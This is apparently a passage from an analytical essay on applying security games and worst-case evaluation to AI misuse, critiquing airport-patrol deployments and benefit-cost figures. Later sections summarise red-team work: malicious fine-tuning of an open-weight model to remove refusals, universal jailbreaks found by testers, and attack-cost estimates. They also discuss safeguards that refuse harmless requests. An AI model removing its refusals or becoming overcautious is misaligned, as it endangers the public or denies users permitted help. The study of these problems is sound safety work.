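The fraudster benefits far more from hiding his goals than the intruder does. He makes his money from fraud, and he draws the reviewers away from it by seeming to want intrusion above all. The intruder already wants roughly what hurts the provider most, so he has little to hide.

Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, reached the same conclusion independently. In their example, a defender has one guard for three targets. Against an honest attacker, she guards each target a third of the time. By posing as a different kind of attacker, he gets her to leave the third target unguarded, and his gain there rises from 1/3 to 1. They also show that an attacker who really is purely hostile gains nothing by lying. The theorem depends on the structure of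 security games and can fail in other Stackelberg games. For those, *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) considers which equilibrium would benefit a follower most, among those he could trick the leader into learning.

Gan and colleagues also look for a defence in which the defender announces in advance how it will respond to each type it might seem to face. The response doesn't have to be the best one against a real attacker of that type. In the example, the provider could respond to an apparently hostile attacker by reviewing fraud slightly more than 2/7 of the time. A hostile attacker would then strictly prefer intrusion, so a fraudster posing as one would have to attempt intrusion too. He would gain about 0.57, less than he gets without posing. The intruder could still gain a little by posing, but the provider has removed the more harmful deception.

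In their simulations, the benefit of such policies depended on which types the defender thought possible. When the types were randomly generated, the defender lost very little by ignoring manipulation. When the list always included a purely hostile type, the defender lost a lot by ignoring manipulation, and the best policy sometimes recovered nearly everything the defender would have had against honest attackers. In the example too, if the provider believes that only fraudsters and intruders exist, neither gains by imitating the other and staying in role, because he would earn 0.5 per attack instead of 1.5. A short list of types therefore protects the provider against this kind of lie but leaves it unprepared for a purely hostile attacker.

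The theory also assumes that a single attacker supplies all the defender's data, but an AI provider faces many attackers. An attacker responsible for one attack in a thousand can hardly change the provider's estimate of the mix of attackers. If he disguised his aims to mislead the provider, he would make the whole sacrifice while every other attacker shared the benefit. A single organization with hundreds of accounts would have more influence. Resellers control that many accounts, but their customers have different aims and little reason to coordinate a deception.

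## What physical security games showed in the field

Police officers, air marshals, coast guards and wildlife rangers have planned patrols with security games since 2007. Kim and colleagues cite this history as a reason to try the games in AI safety and say they have saved the US government over $100 million. Several agencies kept using the games for years, but it is hard to establish whether the games prevented attacks or whether real attackers resembled the modelled ones, because most of these systems guard against attacks that hardly ever happen.

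### The five best-known systems

| System | User and task | Start and later history |
|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police: road checkpoints and dog patrols | In use since August 2007, upgraded in 2014 |
| IRIS | US Federal Air Marshal Service: which flights carry marshals | Pilot from October 2009 |
| PROTECT | US Coast Guard: patrols in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports | Six years of use by the time of a benefit-cost study in the late 2010s |
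| TRUSTS | Los Angeles Metro: fare inspections | Evaluated on the transit system |
| PAWS | Wildlife rangers: patrols against poaching | Tested in Malaysia and Uganda, then used in operations |

ARMOR was the first physical security game used in the field. It schedules officers and dogs at Los Angeles International Airport, which has too few of them to watch every road and all eight terminals. The software solves a Bayesian Stackelberg game with several attacker types, then draws each schedule at random from the resulting probabilities. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues, who developed it, say in *Security Applications* (2009) that the police can override a schedule but rarely do.

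IRIS applies the same idea to a far larger problem: scheduling thousands of air marshals across tens of thousands of flights. A game of that size can need hundreds of thousands of numbers, so the developers built a method for calculating most of them from a smaller set of expert judgements. PROTECT replaced the assumption of a perfectly rational attacker with a quantal response model.

The first three systems seem to have stayed in use. The Center for Risk and Economic Analysis of Threats and Emergencies (CREATE), a research centre at the University of Southern California, developed ARMOR with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. Its fact sheet (CREATE, 2025) lists the airport police, the air marshals and the Coast Guard as current users of some version of ARMOR. It also quotes a Coast Guard research official, who says that PROTECT "significantly influenced current and future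 maritime security policy". That is good evidence that the Coast Guard valued the system, but an agency can value a scheduling tool simply because it saves planners time.

### Why a quiet airport proves little

Five months after ARMOR went into use, Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008) reported that the airport had had no terrorist incidents since, but noted that it is hard to credit software with something that didn't happen. If terrorists attacked the airport once every ten years on average without ARMOR, there would still be a 96 per cent chance of no attack in any five months, and a 37 per cent chance of none in ten years.

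Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, describe further obstacles to evaluation. Researchers could measure ARMOR's effect by switching it on and off on different days, but Taylor and colleagues call this impractical at best and unethical at worst. Much of the relevant data is secret. Deterrence may be the system's main benefit, but measuring it would require counting the attacks that people considered but abandoned. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues add that the economy, world politics and the number of travellers change while a system is in use, and any of these could affect the number of attacks.

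Taylor and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of test because no single one is conclusive. Mathematical analysis is cheap and precise, but its results depend on the model's assumptions. Laboratory studies involve real human decisions, but the participants are not terrorists. A red team can probe the actual defences, although an unannounced mock attack on armed guards is dangerous and a single attempt may not be typical. Experts can judge the whole defence, including the parts that attackers cannot see, but their opinions are hard to quantify.

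What counts as success also depends on whose losses matter. If ARMOR leads an attacker to choose another airport, Taylor and colleagues count that as a success, because the police bought the system to protect Los Angeles. But the attack still happens, and a national government would want to count the damage at the other airport.

### The evidence for ARMOR

In the most impressive result, which was calculated from the model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule gave the police a higher expected payoff than six teams assigned to terminals uniformly at random. ARMOR also did better than uniform schedules for every mix of two attacker types that Taylor and colleagues tried. These calculations assume that attackers have the payoffs in the model and choose perfectly.

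Taylor and colleagues also tested whether it mattered if an attacker settled ties between targets in favour of the police, against them or at random. The choice made little difference to the expected payoff. That is reassuring, because in the two-domain example the way ties are settled changes the provider's loss from 1 to 7.5. The difference may have been small because the modelled attackers and the police ranked the terminals similarly, so that tied targets were about equally bad for the police.

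In the other test, they multiplied the police's losses from successful attacks by four. The plan stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed only slightly with two. We learn little from this about the harder problem of estimating what attackers want. In the two-domain example too, the provider's losses don't affect its plan, which depends only on the fraudster's gains. A more useful test would have changed the attackers' payoffs. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the models can be quite sensitive to errors in payoffs.

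In the laboratory game with pirates and treasure, ARMOR's plans beat uniform random plans in every condition, often by a large margin. The earlier results from this game show that players did not choose as the standard model predicted, so ARMOR's success cannot be due to a correct prediction of their choices. Placing more guards where more is at stake may be enough to beat an even spread. The players also saw the true payoffs, while the airport's experts had to guess what a terrorist would gain.

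Records from the airport offer the only evidence about real offenders. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR-scheduled checkpoints, including 22 guns in one vehicle. Taylor and colleagues call such data encouraging but inconclusive, yet they suggest that the police were catching potential attackers at a high rate. The data cannot show this, because nobody knows how many armed drivers passed unnoticed, and someone with a gun in the car is not necessarily planning an attack.

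The police also reported more arrests for drugs and concealed firearms after ARMOR's introduction, but they had changed several things at once. Previously, they staffed one checkpoint a day and left it in place all day, following a fixed sequence that eventually repeated. Afterwards, a larger budget allowed several checkpoints, which the police moved during the day. Doubling the number of checkpoints would probably lead police to find many more guns under any schedule.

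Taylor and colleagues propose a better comparison, between the number of suspects stopped at checkpoints and the number stopped by other methods. If only the number stopped at checkpoints rose after August 2007, a general increase in crime would be an unlikely explanation. The extra checkpoints could still explain the rise, so researchers would also need to compare arrests per checkpoint hour. The police considered these statistics sensitive and did not give them to researchers.

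Senior officers praised ARMOR. One told Congress that the airport was safer than it had been eighteen months earlier, partly because of the system. In a separate study, Israeli transport security experts called it a key component of the airport's defences. Such experts would probably notice an obvious flaw, but they would find it much harder to tell how much of an improvement came from the game and how much from additional staff.

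### Where the $100 million comes from

Kim and colleagues cite two benefit-cost studies to support their figure. *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (Farrow and von Winterfeldt, 2020) assesses airport patrols and the assignment of air marshals to international flights. *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2019) covers ten research products chosen by Coast Guard staff and estimates their combined median net benefit at about $385 million, with a range from $54 million to $877 million.

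Most of that $385 million comes from products other than security games. Maya (2019), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)*, attributes about $256 million to a model that forecasts coastal flooding. The other products include swabs for detecting explosives and a tool for identifying hoax emergency calls. The two security games, PROTECT and ARMOR, contribute $35.5 million and $29.0 million, together about a sixth of the total.

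IRIS appears in a later summary, von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*.

| System | Cost | Median net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS | $1.8 million | $529.8 million |
| PROTECT | $0.7 million | $35.5 million |
| ARMOR | $1.1 million | $29.0 million |

The three estimates total about $594 million, well above the figure Kim and colleagues give. Without IRIS, the air marshals' system, the total is $64.5 million, so the claim of over $100 million depends on the IRIS estimate.

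"Saved" is also a misleading word for much of this money. Maya classifies ARMOR's benefit as a cost saving, but PROTECT's as a reduction in vulnerability at the same cost. The Coast Guard's $35.5 million is analysts' estimate of what the added security was worth, not extra money it could spend.

ARMOR's own calculation is detailed enough to check.

| Item | Benefit per year |
|---|---|
| Two patrol teams instead of four, with a quarter of hours at overtime rates | $3,031,891 |
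| Additional drug seizures | $130,000 |
| Additional weapon seizures | $15,000 |
| Total | $3,176,891 |

This gives $31.8 million over ten years, or $30.7 million after costs. The median of $29.0 million comes from a simulation that allows for uncertainty in the inputs. About 95 per cent of the benefit is staff time, and the calculation does not count any prevented attacks.

The estimated saving therefore assumes that ARMOR let the airport do with two teams what would otherwise have taken four. That matches the model's result for dog patrols, where three teams did better than six, although the slides don't include the analysts' reasoning for the one-half figure. The assumption seems to conflict with Taylor and colleagues' report that the police used more checkpoints after ARMOR, thanks to a larger budget. Both can be true if the analysts compared ARMOR with a hypothetical airport that got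 the same protection using the old scheduling methods. In that case, the saving is the cost of teams the airport never had to hire, and its size depends on how much better the new schedules were. Any such saving would go first to the airport's police force, not to the federal government.

Without the staff savings, ARMOR would have come out only $390,000 ahead over ten years, with seizures worth $1.45 million and costs of $1.06 million. The seizure total may be too high, because the slides describe 15 extra drug seizures a year worth $1,000 each, which would come to $15,000, not $130,000. With the lower figure, seizures would be worth $300,000 over the decade, less than ARMOR's costs.

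CREATE, which carried out these assessments, had also developed ARMOR. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues present the analyses as order-of-magnitude estimates and say that peer reviewers judged them favourably. Benefits exceeded costs in all 25 projects assessed, but those projects were selected, so this does not mean that the same is true of security research in general. According to the summary, the main difficulty is that an analyst has to know how well the agency performed before it had the new tool, which is hard to estimate.

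### The air marshals

The largest estimate is for the system whose effect is hardest to observe. Farrow and von Winterfeldt say that their data are sparse and the reduction in risk is very uncertain. They can value a relative improvement in security without knowing the absolute level of security, "given the rationality assumption". In a benefit-cost model, that assumption presumably means that the agency already spends about as much on security as security is worth.

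In an invented example, an agency spends $800 million a year on air marshals, and a new scheduling tool makes them 5 per cent more effective. Getting the same improvement by hiring would cost about $40 million more a year. Assuming the agency's budget is rational, the improvement is worth roughly that much. This estimate doesn't depend on how many attacks the marshals prevent, so it would be just as large if they prevented none and the improvement was worth nothing.

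The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Aviation Security* (2017) found that air marshals cost about $800 million in fiscal year 2015. Officials named deterrence as one of the marshals' main contributions, but the Transportation Security Administration had no information on whether the marshals deterred anyone. It did have data on how well its passenger screening, baggage screening and explosives dogs worked. GAO recommended finding ways to measure deterrence, starting with the air marshals, and the Department of Homeland Security agreed.

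A record of attacks would probably never show whether the air marshals are worth their $800 million a year. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues estimate that the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center cost the US economy about $150 billion, mostly because people flew less for almost two years. The marshals would cover their cost by preventing one loss of that size about every 190 years, so an agency could run the programme for decades without learning whether it met that standard.

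Other audits raise doubts about the information behind the schedules. Seven years after the IRIS pilot began, GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016) found that the service based its deployments only partly on assessed risk, and identified three ways it could take better account of risk. According to the audit, as quoted by a former air marshal in an opinion article for HSToday, the service had relied on 30 experts' "intuitive, qualitative perceptions" of threats and vulnerabilities. An algorithm that turns such ratings into an unpredictable schedule cannot make them more accurate.

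According to HSToday's *Federal Air Marshals Suffer from Scheduling Unpredictability, Sleep Deprivation*, the service also revised its deployment strategy in March 2018 to cover more of the high-risk missions that it typically learns about 72 hours ahead. A plan based on long-run odds has to leave room for such information. The change also meant that marshals' schedules had to accommodate missions at short notice. A benefit-cost study that counts only the cost of developing and maintaining a tool would miss burdens like this.

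Congress has continued to fund the programme. A more recent GAO report puts its funding at $735 million for fiscal year 2023, with a request for $843 million for 2025. Neither the funding nor the audits show how much IRIS contributes, since a good schedule can only improve the use of marshals if marshals are useful.

### Unpredictable schedules and correct attacker models

A security game replaces a defender's predictable pattern with random choices, and it weights those choices by what attackers are thought to want. These two effects are easy to confuse. *Using Game Theory in Public Domains* (Špačková and Špaček, 2020) reproduces a small example from the security-game literature that lets us separate them. One police unit guards one of two terminals, and each cell gives the police's payoff followed by the attacker's.

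| | Attack on terminal 1 | Attack on terminal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Police at terminal 1 | 5, −3 | −1, 1 |
| Police at terminal 2 | −5, 5 | 2, −1 |

The best fixed plan for the police is to always guard terminal 1, but the attacker then goes to terminal 2 and the police get −1. If they choose a terminal each day by tossing a fair coin, the attacker prefers terminal 1, where his expected payoff is 1, and the police get 0 on average. If they guard terminal 1 on 60 per cent of days, the attacker's expected payoff is 0.2 at either terminal, and under the tie rule the police get 1 on average.

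Unpredictability alone therefore accounts for half of the improvement from −1 to 1. For the other half, the police need to know the attacker's payoffs. They also need him to break the tie in their favor, because an attack on terminal 2 would give them only 0.2.

In the two-domain example, the provider loses 2 under an even lottery and 1 under the equilibrium plan, but the even lottery is much less sensitive to mistakes about the attacker's payoffs. If intrusion is worth 2.1 to the fraudster instead of 2, the provider still loses 2 under the even lottery, but its loss under the equilibrium plan rises to 7.5. An even lottery can be a poor plan when one target is far more valuable than the others, but a defender can at least compare it with the optimized plan before relying on estimates of the attacker's payoffs.

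The strongest argument for ARMOR is that it made checkpoints harder to predict. The old sequence of checkpoints repeated, so someone who watched long enough could work out where the police would be on a given day. Taylor and colleagues note that people are bad at producing random schedules by hand, so software probably helped. This benefit does not require a precise estimate of what any terrorist wants.

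Testing ARMOR's weighting requires comparing it with an even lottery, and that comparison has been made only in the model and the laboratory. Before-and-after figures from the airport could not isolate the effect of the weighting even if they were complete, because the old schedule was neither random nor weighted by the importance of the targets. A field trial would need at least three groups of days or places with equal patrol hours, one using the old routine, one using an even lottery and one using the game's plan.

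In Security Magazine's product notice *Uses Game Theory to Enhance Security Patrols and Programs*, the software company Armorway reports that Coast Guard patrols became more than 60 per cent more effective during a trial. The notice omits how the company measured effectiveness and what it compared the patrols with, so the figure could reflect unpredictability, better weighting, closer supervision during the trial, or a score calculated by the model.

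### Where attacks are frequent

Fare dodging and poaching happen often, so they give researchers a better chance to check the modelled attacker. Sinha and colleagues report that researchers evaluated TRUSTS for deterring fare evasion on the Los Angeles Metro. They also report that PAWS became part of operations after extensive evaluations in Malaysia and in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park. Their survey gives no figures from these evaluations, so it is evidence that the systems were adopted but not of how much they helped. It also mentions tests by groups in Israel, Chile and Argentina, which matter because the University of Southern California both developed and evaluated many of the earlier systems.

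Fare inspection is an almost ideal setting for such a check. The modeller knows that the offender gains the price of a ticket, and inspectors learn immediately whether each passenger they inspect has paid. If they choose passengers at random, the share found without tickets is an unbiased estimate of the share among all passengers.

Suppose a ticket costs 2 and the fine is 100. A passenger who cares only about money and knows the odds buys a ticket when the chance of inspection is above 2 per cent. Under this model, everyone would dodge the fare when the chance is 1 per cent and pay when it is 3 per cent. If raising the chance from 1 to 3 per cent only reduces the share of dodgers from 12 to 10 per cent, the model is badly wrong. Most people evidently pay for other reasons, such as honesty or habit, and most dodgers either do not know the odds or do not respond to them.

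A trial of this kind has to measure evasion and not just count fines.

| Chance of inspection | Share without a ticket | Fines per 10,000 passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 12 |
| 3% | 10% | 30 |
| 3% | 2% | 6 |

In this invented example, the second row shows the result if inspection deters hardly anyone, and the third shows the result if it deters most dodgers. Deterrence produces the fewest fines, so an operator that judged schedules by fines would choose the wrong one. The rise in arrests at the Los Angeles airport is similarly ambiguous, because more arrests can mean that officers were in better places or that more offenders came.

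Poaching is harder to measure because rangers learn about a snare only if they find it. Sinha and colleagues describe a common model in which the chance that a poacher chooses area t is proportional to

exp(w × c_t + a_t),

where c_t is the coverage of the area, a_t is its attractiveness, and w is a negative number that measures how strongly patrols discourage poachers. They write that behavioural models like this one matter in wildlife protection because poachers cannot be expected to act fully strategically.

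To estimate w, rangers could change the coverage of one area and see how the number of snares changes relative to an area where patrols stay the same. Suppose they raise coverage from 0.2 to 0.3 in an area that originally had 100 snares, and find each snare with a probability equal to the coverage.

| True w | Snares set before and after | Snares found before and after | w estimated from the finds |
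|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 100, then 37 | 20, then 11 | about −6 |
| −3 | 100, then 74 | 20, then 22 | about +1 |

In the first row, the rangers greatly underestimate how much poachers avoid them. In the second, patrols appear to attract poachers, even though they reduced the number of snares by a quarter. To correct the error, the researchers would have to model detection separately. An AI provider that learns about misuse only from the traffic its reviewers read has the same problem.

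Finding snares where a model predicted them is weak evidence for the model, because rangers who search hard in a poaching area will find some anyway. A stronger test would also send patrols to areas the model rated as safe, for the same number of hours, without telling the rangers how the model rated each area. If rangers find far more snares per kilometre in the areas rated as dangerous, the model can predict poaching.

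Such a result still would not show that a game describes poachers better than a simpler forecast. A forecast could rank areas by past finds, distance from a road and similar facts without any theory of how poachers choose, and it may predict just as well as long as patrols stay roughly the same. In the two-domain example, a forecaster who had seen only fraud attempts while fraud coverage was 0.70 would predict fraud again each day and be right. The forecast and the game disagree only if the provider raises fraud coverage above 0.75, when the game predicts that attackers will switch to intrusion.

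The two kinds of model therefore need to be compared after rangers deliberately change their patrols. If poachers move where the behavioural model predicts, it has provided information that past locations alone could not. If they stay put, the simpler forecast is the better guide, and rangers can patrol where poaching is most common without worrying much about how poachers will respond. Poachers attack often enough to make this test possible, and most single errors do limited harm. These conditions rarely hold at an airport.

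### How AI deployment compares

AI misuse combines features of these settings.

| | Airport security | Fare inspection and poaching | AI misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Eight terminals and a few roads | A transit network, or parks of over 2,500 square kilometres | No fixed list |
| Attacks the defender sees | Almost none | Many | Many scams and intrusions, few of the most dangerous attempts |
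| Change in targets and methods | Slow | Fairly slow | Fast |
| Cost of testing the defence | A visit, time and some risk of arrest | A fine or a lost snare | A prompt, or at worst a banned account |

A provider's main advantage is that attacks are frequent. Taylor and colleagues contrast airport security with the detection of fraud and computer intrusion, where companies have large amounts of data on known attacks, can often tell afterwards which alarms were false, and can compare several strategies on live traffic. Much AI misuse is similar. Anthropic's analysis of malicious cyber activity covered 832 banned accounts in a single year, far more cases than an airport could expect. But like the snares that rangers find, those accounts are only the detected cases, and the number of undetected ones is unknown.

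A provider could compare two review plans on live traffic, which airport police cannot easily do with two schedules. But splitting accounts between the plans can measure detection much better than deterrence. Suppose the provider reviews fraud with probability 0.70 for half of its accounts and 0.80 for the other half. A fraudster who does not know which half he is in responds to the average probability, 0.75, so the trial does not measure how he would respond if either plan applied to everyone.

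The provider could instead change the plan for all accounts at regular intervals. Attackers would need time to notice each change, so the intervals could not be too short, but if they were long, other changes would distort the comparison. Among the accounts in Anthropic's analysis, for example, the share with at least a medium risk score rose sharply from the first half of the year to the second. A provider that introduced a new review plan in the middle of that year might have blamed it for an increase that had other causes.

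Trial results also go out of date sooner when the system changes quickly. The airport used the original ARMOR for about six years before the upgrade, and its terminals stayed in the same places. An AI provider may add tools or release a new model within months, which creates new ways to attack. Kim and colleagues concede that the payoffs can shift quickly as a result. If experts take weeks to estimate the attacker's gains, some of their estimates could be out of date before reviewers have gathered enough cases to check them.

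Taylor and colleagues count the time and money an attacker must spend planning a physical attack as a possible benefit of security, because long preparation may discourage him and gives the police more chances to notice him. Someone testing an AI filter can send hundreds of prompts from home and may lose only an account. This ease of probing helps the attacker, but it also helps the provider, because each prompt leaves a record the provider can examine, whereas someone who scouts a checkpoint on foot may leave none.

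The provider can also attack its own system thousands of times without endangering anyone. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, red-team tests measure how many extra days a novice needs because of the safeguards. That is close to the planning effort that Taylor and colleagues find hard to measure at an airport. These tests can replace guesses about attackers' abilities with measurements, but the provider still has to observe criminals to learn what they prefer, because a paid tester's choice between fraud and intrusion depends on the bonus scheme.

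## When to evaluate against the worst case

A provider can measure how hard its safeguards are to beat, but it has much weaker evidence about what its attackers want and how many there are of each kind. Worst-case evaluation doesn't need that evidence. The provider writes a threat model, which states what it assumes an attacker knows, wants and can do. It then plans or tests against the most damaging attacker who fits the model, without estimating how likely that attacker is.

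### Two plans that need no prior

The maximin plan is the plan whose worst outcome, over every attack the threat model allows, is least bad. If c is again the coverage of fraud, the provider expects to lose 4(1 − c) from an attack on fraud and 10c from an attack on intrusion. Raising c reduces the first loss and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

4(1 − c) = 10c, so c = 2/7.

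The provider therefore reviews intrusion with probability 5/7 and loses about 2.86 whichever domain the attacker chooses. This maximin plan uses only the provider's own losses of 10 and 4, which the provider is much better placed to know than the fraudster's gains, the only payoffs used in the equilibrium plan for him. Mistakes about the attacker's payoffs, his precision or the share of intruders cannot raise the loss above this level.

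If every attacker turns out to be a fraudster, this protection makes the provider lose much more than the 1 it could have lost. A plan's regret is the gap between its loss and the loss of the plan that would have been best in hindsight. The minimax regret plan minimizes the largest possible regret.

Suppose the threat model allows fraudsters and intruders. The provider's best possible loss is 1 against fraudsters and 2.5 against intruders. For c between 0.25 and 0.75, each type attacks its favourite domain, so the provider's regret is 4(1 − c) − 1 = 3 − 4c against fraudsters and 10c − 2.5 against intruders. The two regrets are equal, at about 1.43, when c is about 0.39.

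| Plan | Coverage of fraud | Loss if all are fraudsters | Loss if all are intruders | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster plan | 0.75 | 1 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Minimax regret | 0.39 | 2.43 | 3.93 | 1.43 |
| Maximin | 0.29 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 1.86 |
| Intruder plan | 0.25 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |

The provider need not check mixed populations separately. Knowing the exact mix helps it less than knowing each attacker's type, so its regret against a mixture never exceeds the worse of the two regrets in the table. But the minimax regret plan needs more information than the maximin plan, because the lowest possible losses of 1 and 2.5 depend on the attackers' payoffs.

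The maximin plan does better than the fraudster plan exactly when more than 2/7 of attackers are intruders, but in that case the intruder plan does better still. A provider that knew the share of intruders would therefore never need the maximin plan. The maximin plan is useful to a provider that cannot tell whether the share is above or below 2/7.

### How the threat model sets the worst case

The figure of 2.86 holds only if the attacker does not know which traffic the team is reading that day. If the attacker does know, the same plan can lead to a loss of 5.71, and the maximin plan is instead to review intrusion every day, for a loss of 4. The provider can call either plan its worst-case plan, depending on what it thinks an attacker could find out.

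A threat model can also be too broad. Suppose the provider adds extortion to its model and, like intrusion, it would cost 10 if unreviewed. The provider minimizes its worst-case loss, at 5, by splitting the team's time evenly between intrusion and extortion. The team no longer reads any fraud traffic, because an unreviewed fraud costs only 4. If all the attackers are fraudsters, the provider loses 4 per attack, the same as it would with no review team.

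Worst-case evaluation still requires some judgement of probability, because the provider has to decide which attackers are plausible enough to include, and adding one can change the whole plan. The provider needs only a yes or no for each attacker, which is cruder than a prior and can't represent an attacker as possible but very unlikely.

### A worst-case test before release

OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss is the most detailed public example of a worst-case test of an AI model. Gpt-oss is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download and modify it. The developer of such a model cannot review traffic, ban accounts or take the model back.

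Developers had often tested open-weight models by measuring how reliably the released version refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests the wrong model, since a determined attacker can retrain the released one. They therefore trained gpt-oss, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

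In the study's threat model, the attacker has technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. The attacker can collect specialist data but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. The study does not estimate how many such attackers exist or what they would gain, and a worst-case evaluation does not require those estimates.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, without reducing its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to browse the web and gave it specialist data, including material aimed at its weakest skill, finding errors in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system to retrieve hidden text.

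To decide how much capability was too much, Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In simulated networks that required a long attack, all the models failed completely without hints from the researchers.

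An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. That might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws on his own computer, but on a live system so many attempts would probably expose the attacker.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The results contributed to the decision to release the model. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and found that, on most biology tests, one of them already scored about as well. They had not retrained the other models, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

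The study is weaker evidence about the most any attacker could achieve. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. When testers fail to get a model to do something, another method may still succeed. Wallace and colleagues list several methods they did not try, including more elaborate tools and further training on the biological documents that OpenAI filtered out.

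This problem gets worse over time for open weights, because an attacker in 2027 can attack the same model with methods that did not exist in 2025. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported that raising the limits on how much computing power an AI agent may use changes both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

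Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing each new model with existing ones has another weakness, because a series of releases could each add very little risk but together reach a dangerous level. Open models are catching up with closed ones. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open models matched the cyber capabilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

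### Testing safeguards against skilled attackers

If a provider keeps its model on its own servers, an attacker has to get past the safeguards each time he wants help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two years of attempts to get past such safeguards. In every system they have tested, AISI's testers have found at least one universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of harmful request.

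A record of passes and failures would therefore show no progress. But AISI found that the effort required differed by a factor of about 40 between two leading models released six months apart. Experts needed ten minutes to find and apply a known weakness in the first. The second took them more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas, and AISI often found the safeguards much easier to bypass for other kinds of request.

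Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains why the choice of measure matters. Suppose a trial exposes an unsafe system with probability q₁ and an acceptably safe one with probability q₀. If n independent trials find nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe are multiplied by

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

In one of Kaur's examples, an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to one in 2,000. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the odds that it is unsafe are multiplied by only 0.77, which is very weak evidence of safety. In another example, skilled testers would break an unsafe system 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time. One failed attempt by these testers divides the odds by nine, which would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer in the first example.

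However, testers' skill alone does not make their failures informative. If they would break both systems 90 per cent of the time, a failure is no evidence about which one they faced. AISI's testers are close to that position, since they always succeed eventually. The time they need is more informative because it differs so much between systems.

Money is another such measure. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood FAR.AI's attacks, whereas breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. An attacker who can choose his provider can pick the cheapest model to break, so a worst-case test of one company's model provides little information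 about the worst case for the public.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes how defences that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt. Providers have therefore begun to report how well a model resists repeated attempts by an attacker who learns from its replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts the model as successful over n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. By this standard, a model that resists each attempt with probability 0.99 would succeed over 100 independent attempts only 37 per cent of the time.

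OpenAI also gave many of its testers more information than a real attacker would have, including the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. One part of the automated testing used about 200,000 GPU hours, not counting the computing used by the attacking programs. It found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then introduced countermeasures. Four outside companies with less information found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

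Results like these have to be updated as attackers change their methods, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls for continual testing and refinement of safeguards. Independent testers may not always have the access they need for this. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that AISI would not be able to test new models from either company, although both had worked with it before.

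### The costs of preparing for the worst

Stronger safeguards also block people who mean no harm. SecureBio tested Astra's safeguards with biological requests that it had sorted in advance into harmful ones the model should refuse and harmless ones it should answer. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the harmful requests, up from 66.2 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3 per cent of the harmless ones, down from 99 per cent.

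Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how rare harmful requests are. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the new safeguards stop about 0.17 more harmful requests and 370 more harmless ones per 10,000. They are worthwhile only if answering a harmful request does over 2,200 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one. That condition seems easy to meet for help with a biological weapon, but not for a clumsy scam message. SecureBio's requests are unlikely to be typical of ordinary traffic, so the ratio is only a rough illustration.

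The drawback is clearer in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. To check whether a flaw is serious, a defender may want a harmless program that demonstrates it. OpenAI found that Astra completed 2.4 per cent of such tasks under its standard safeguards, but 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defensive work. A worst-case policy that treated every user as a possible attacker would deny defenders nearly all of that help.

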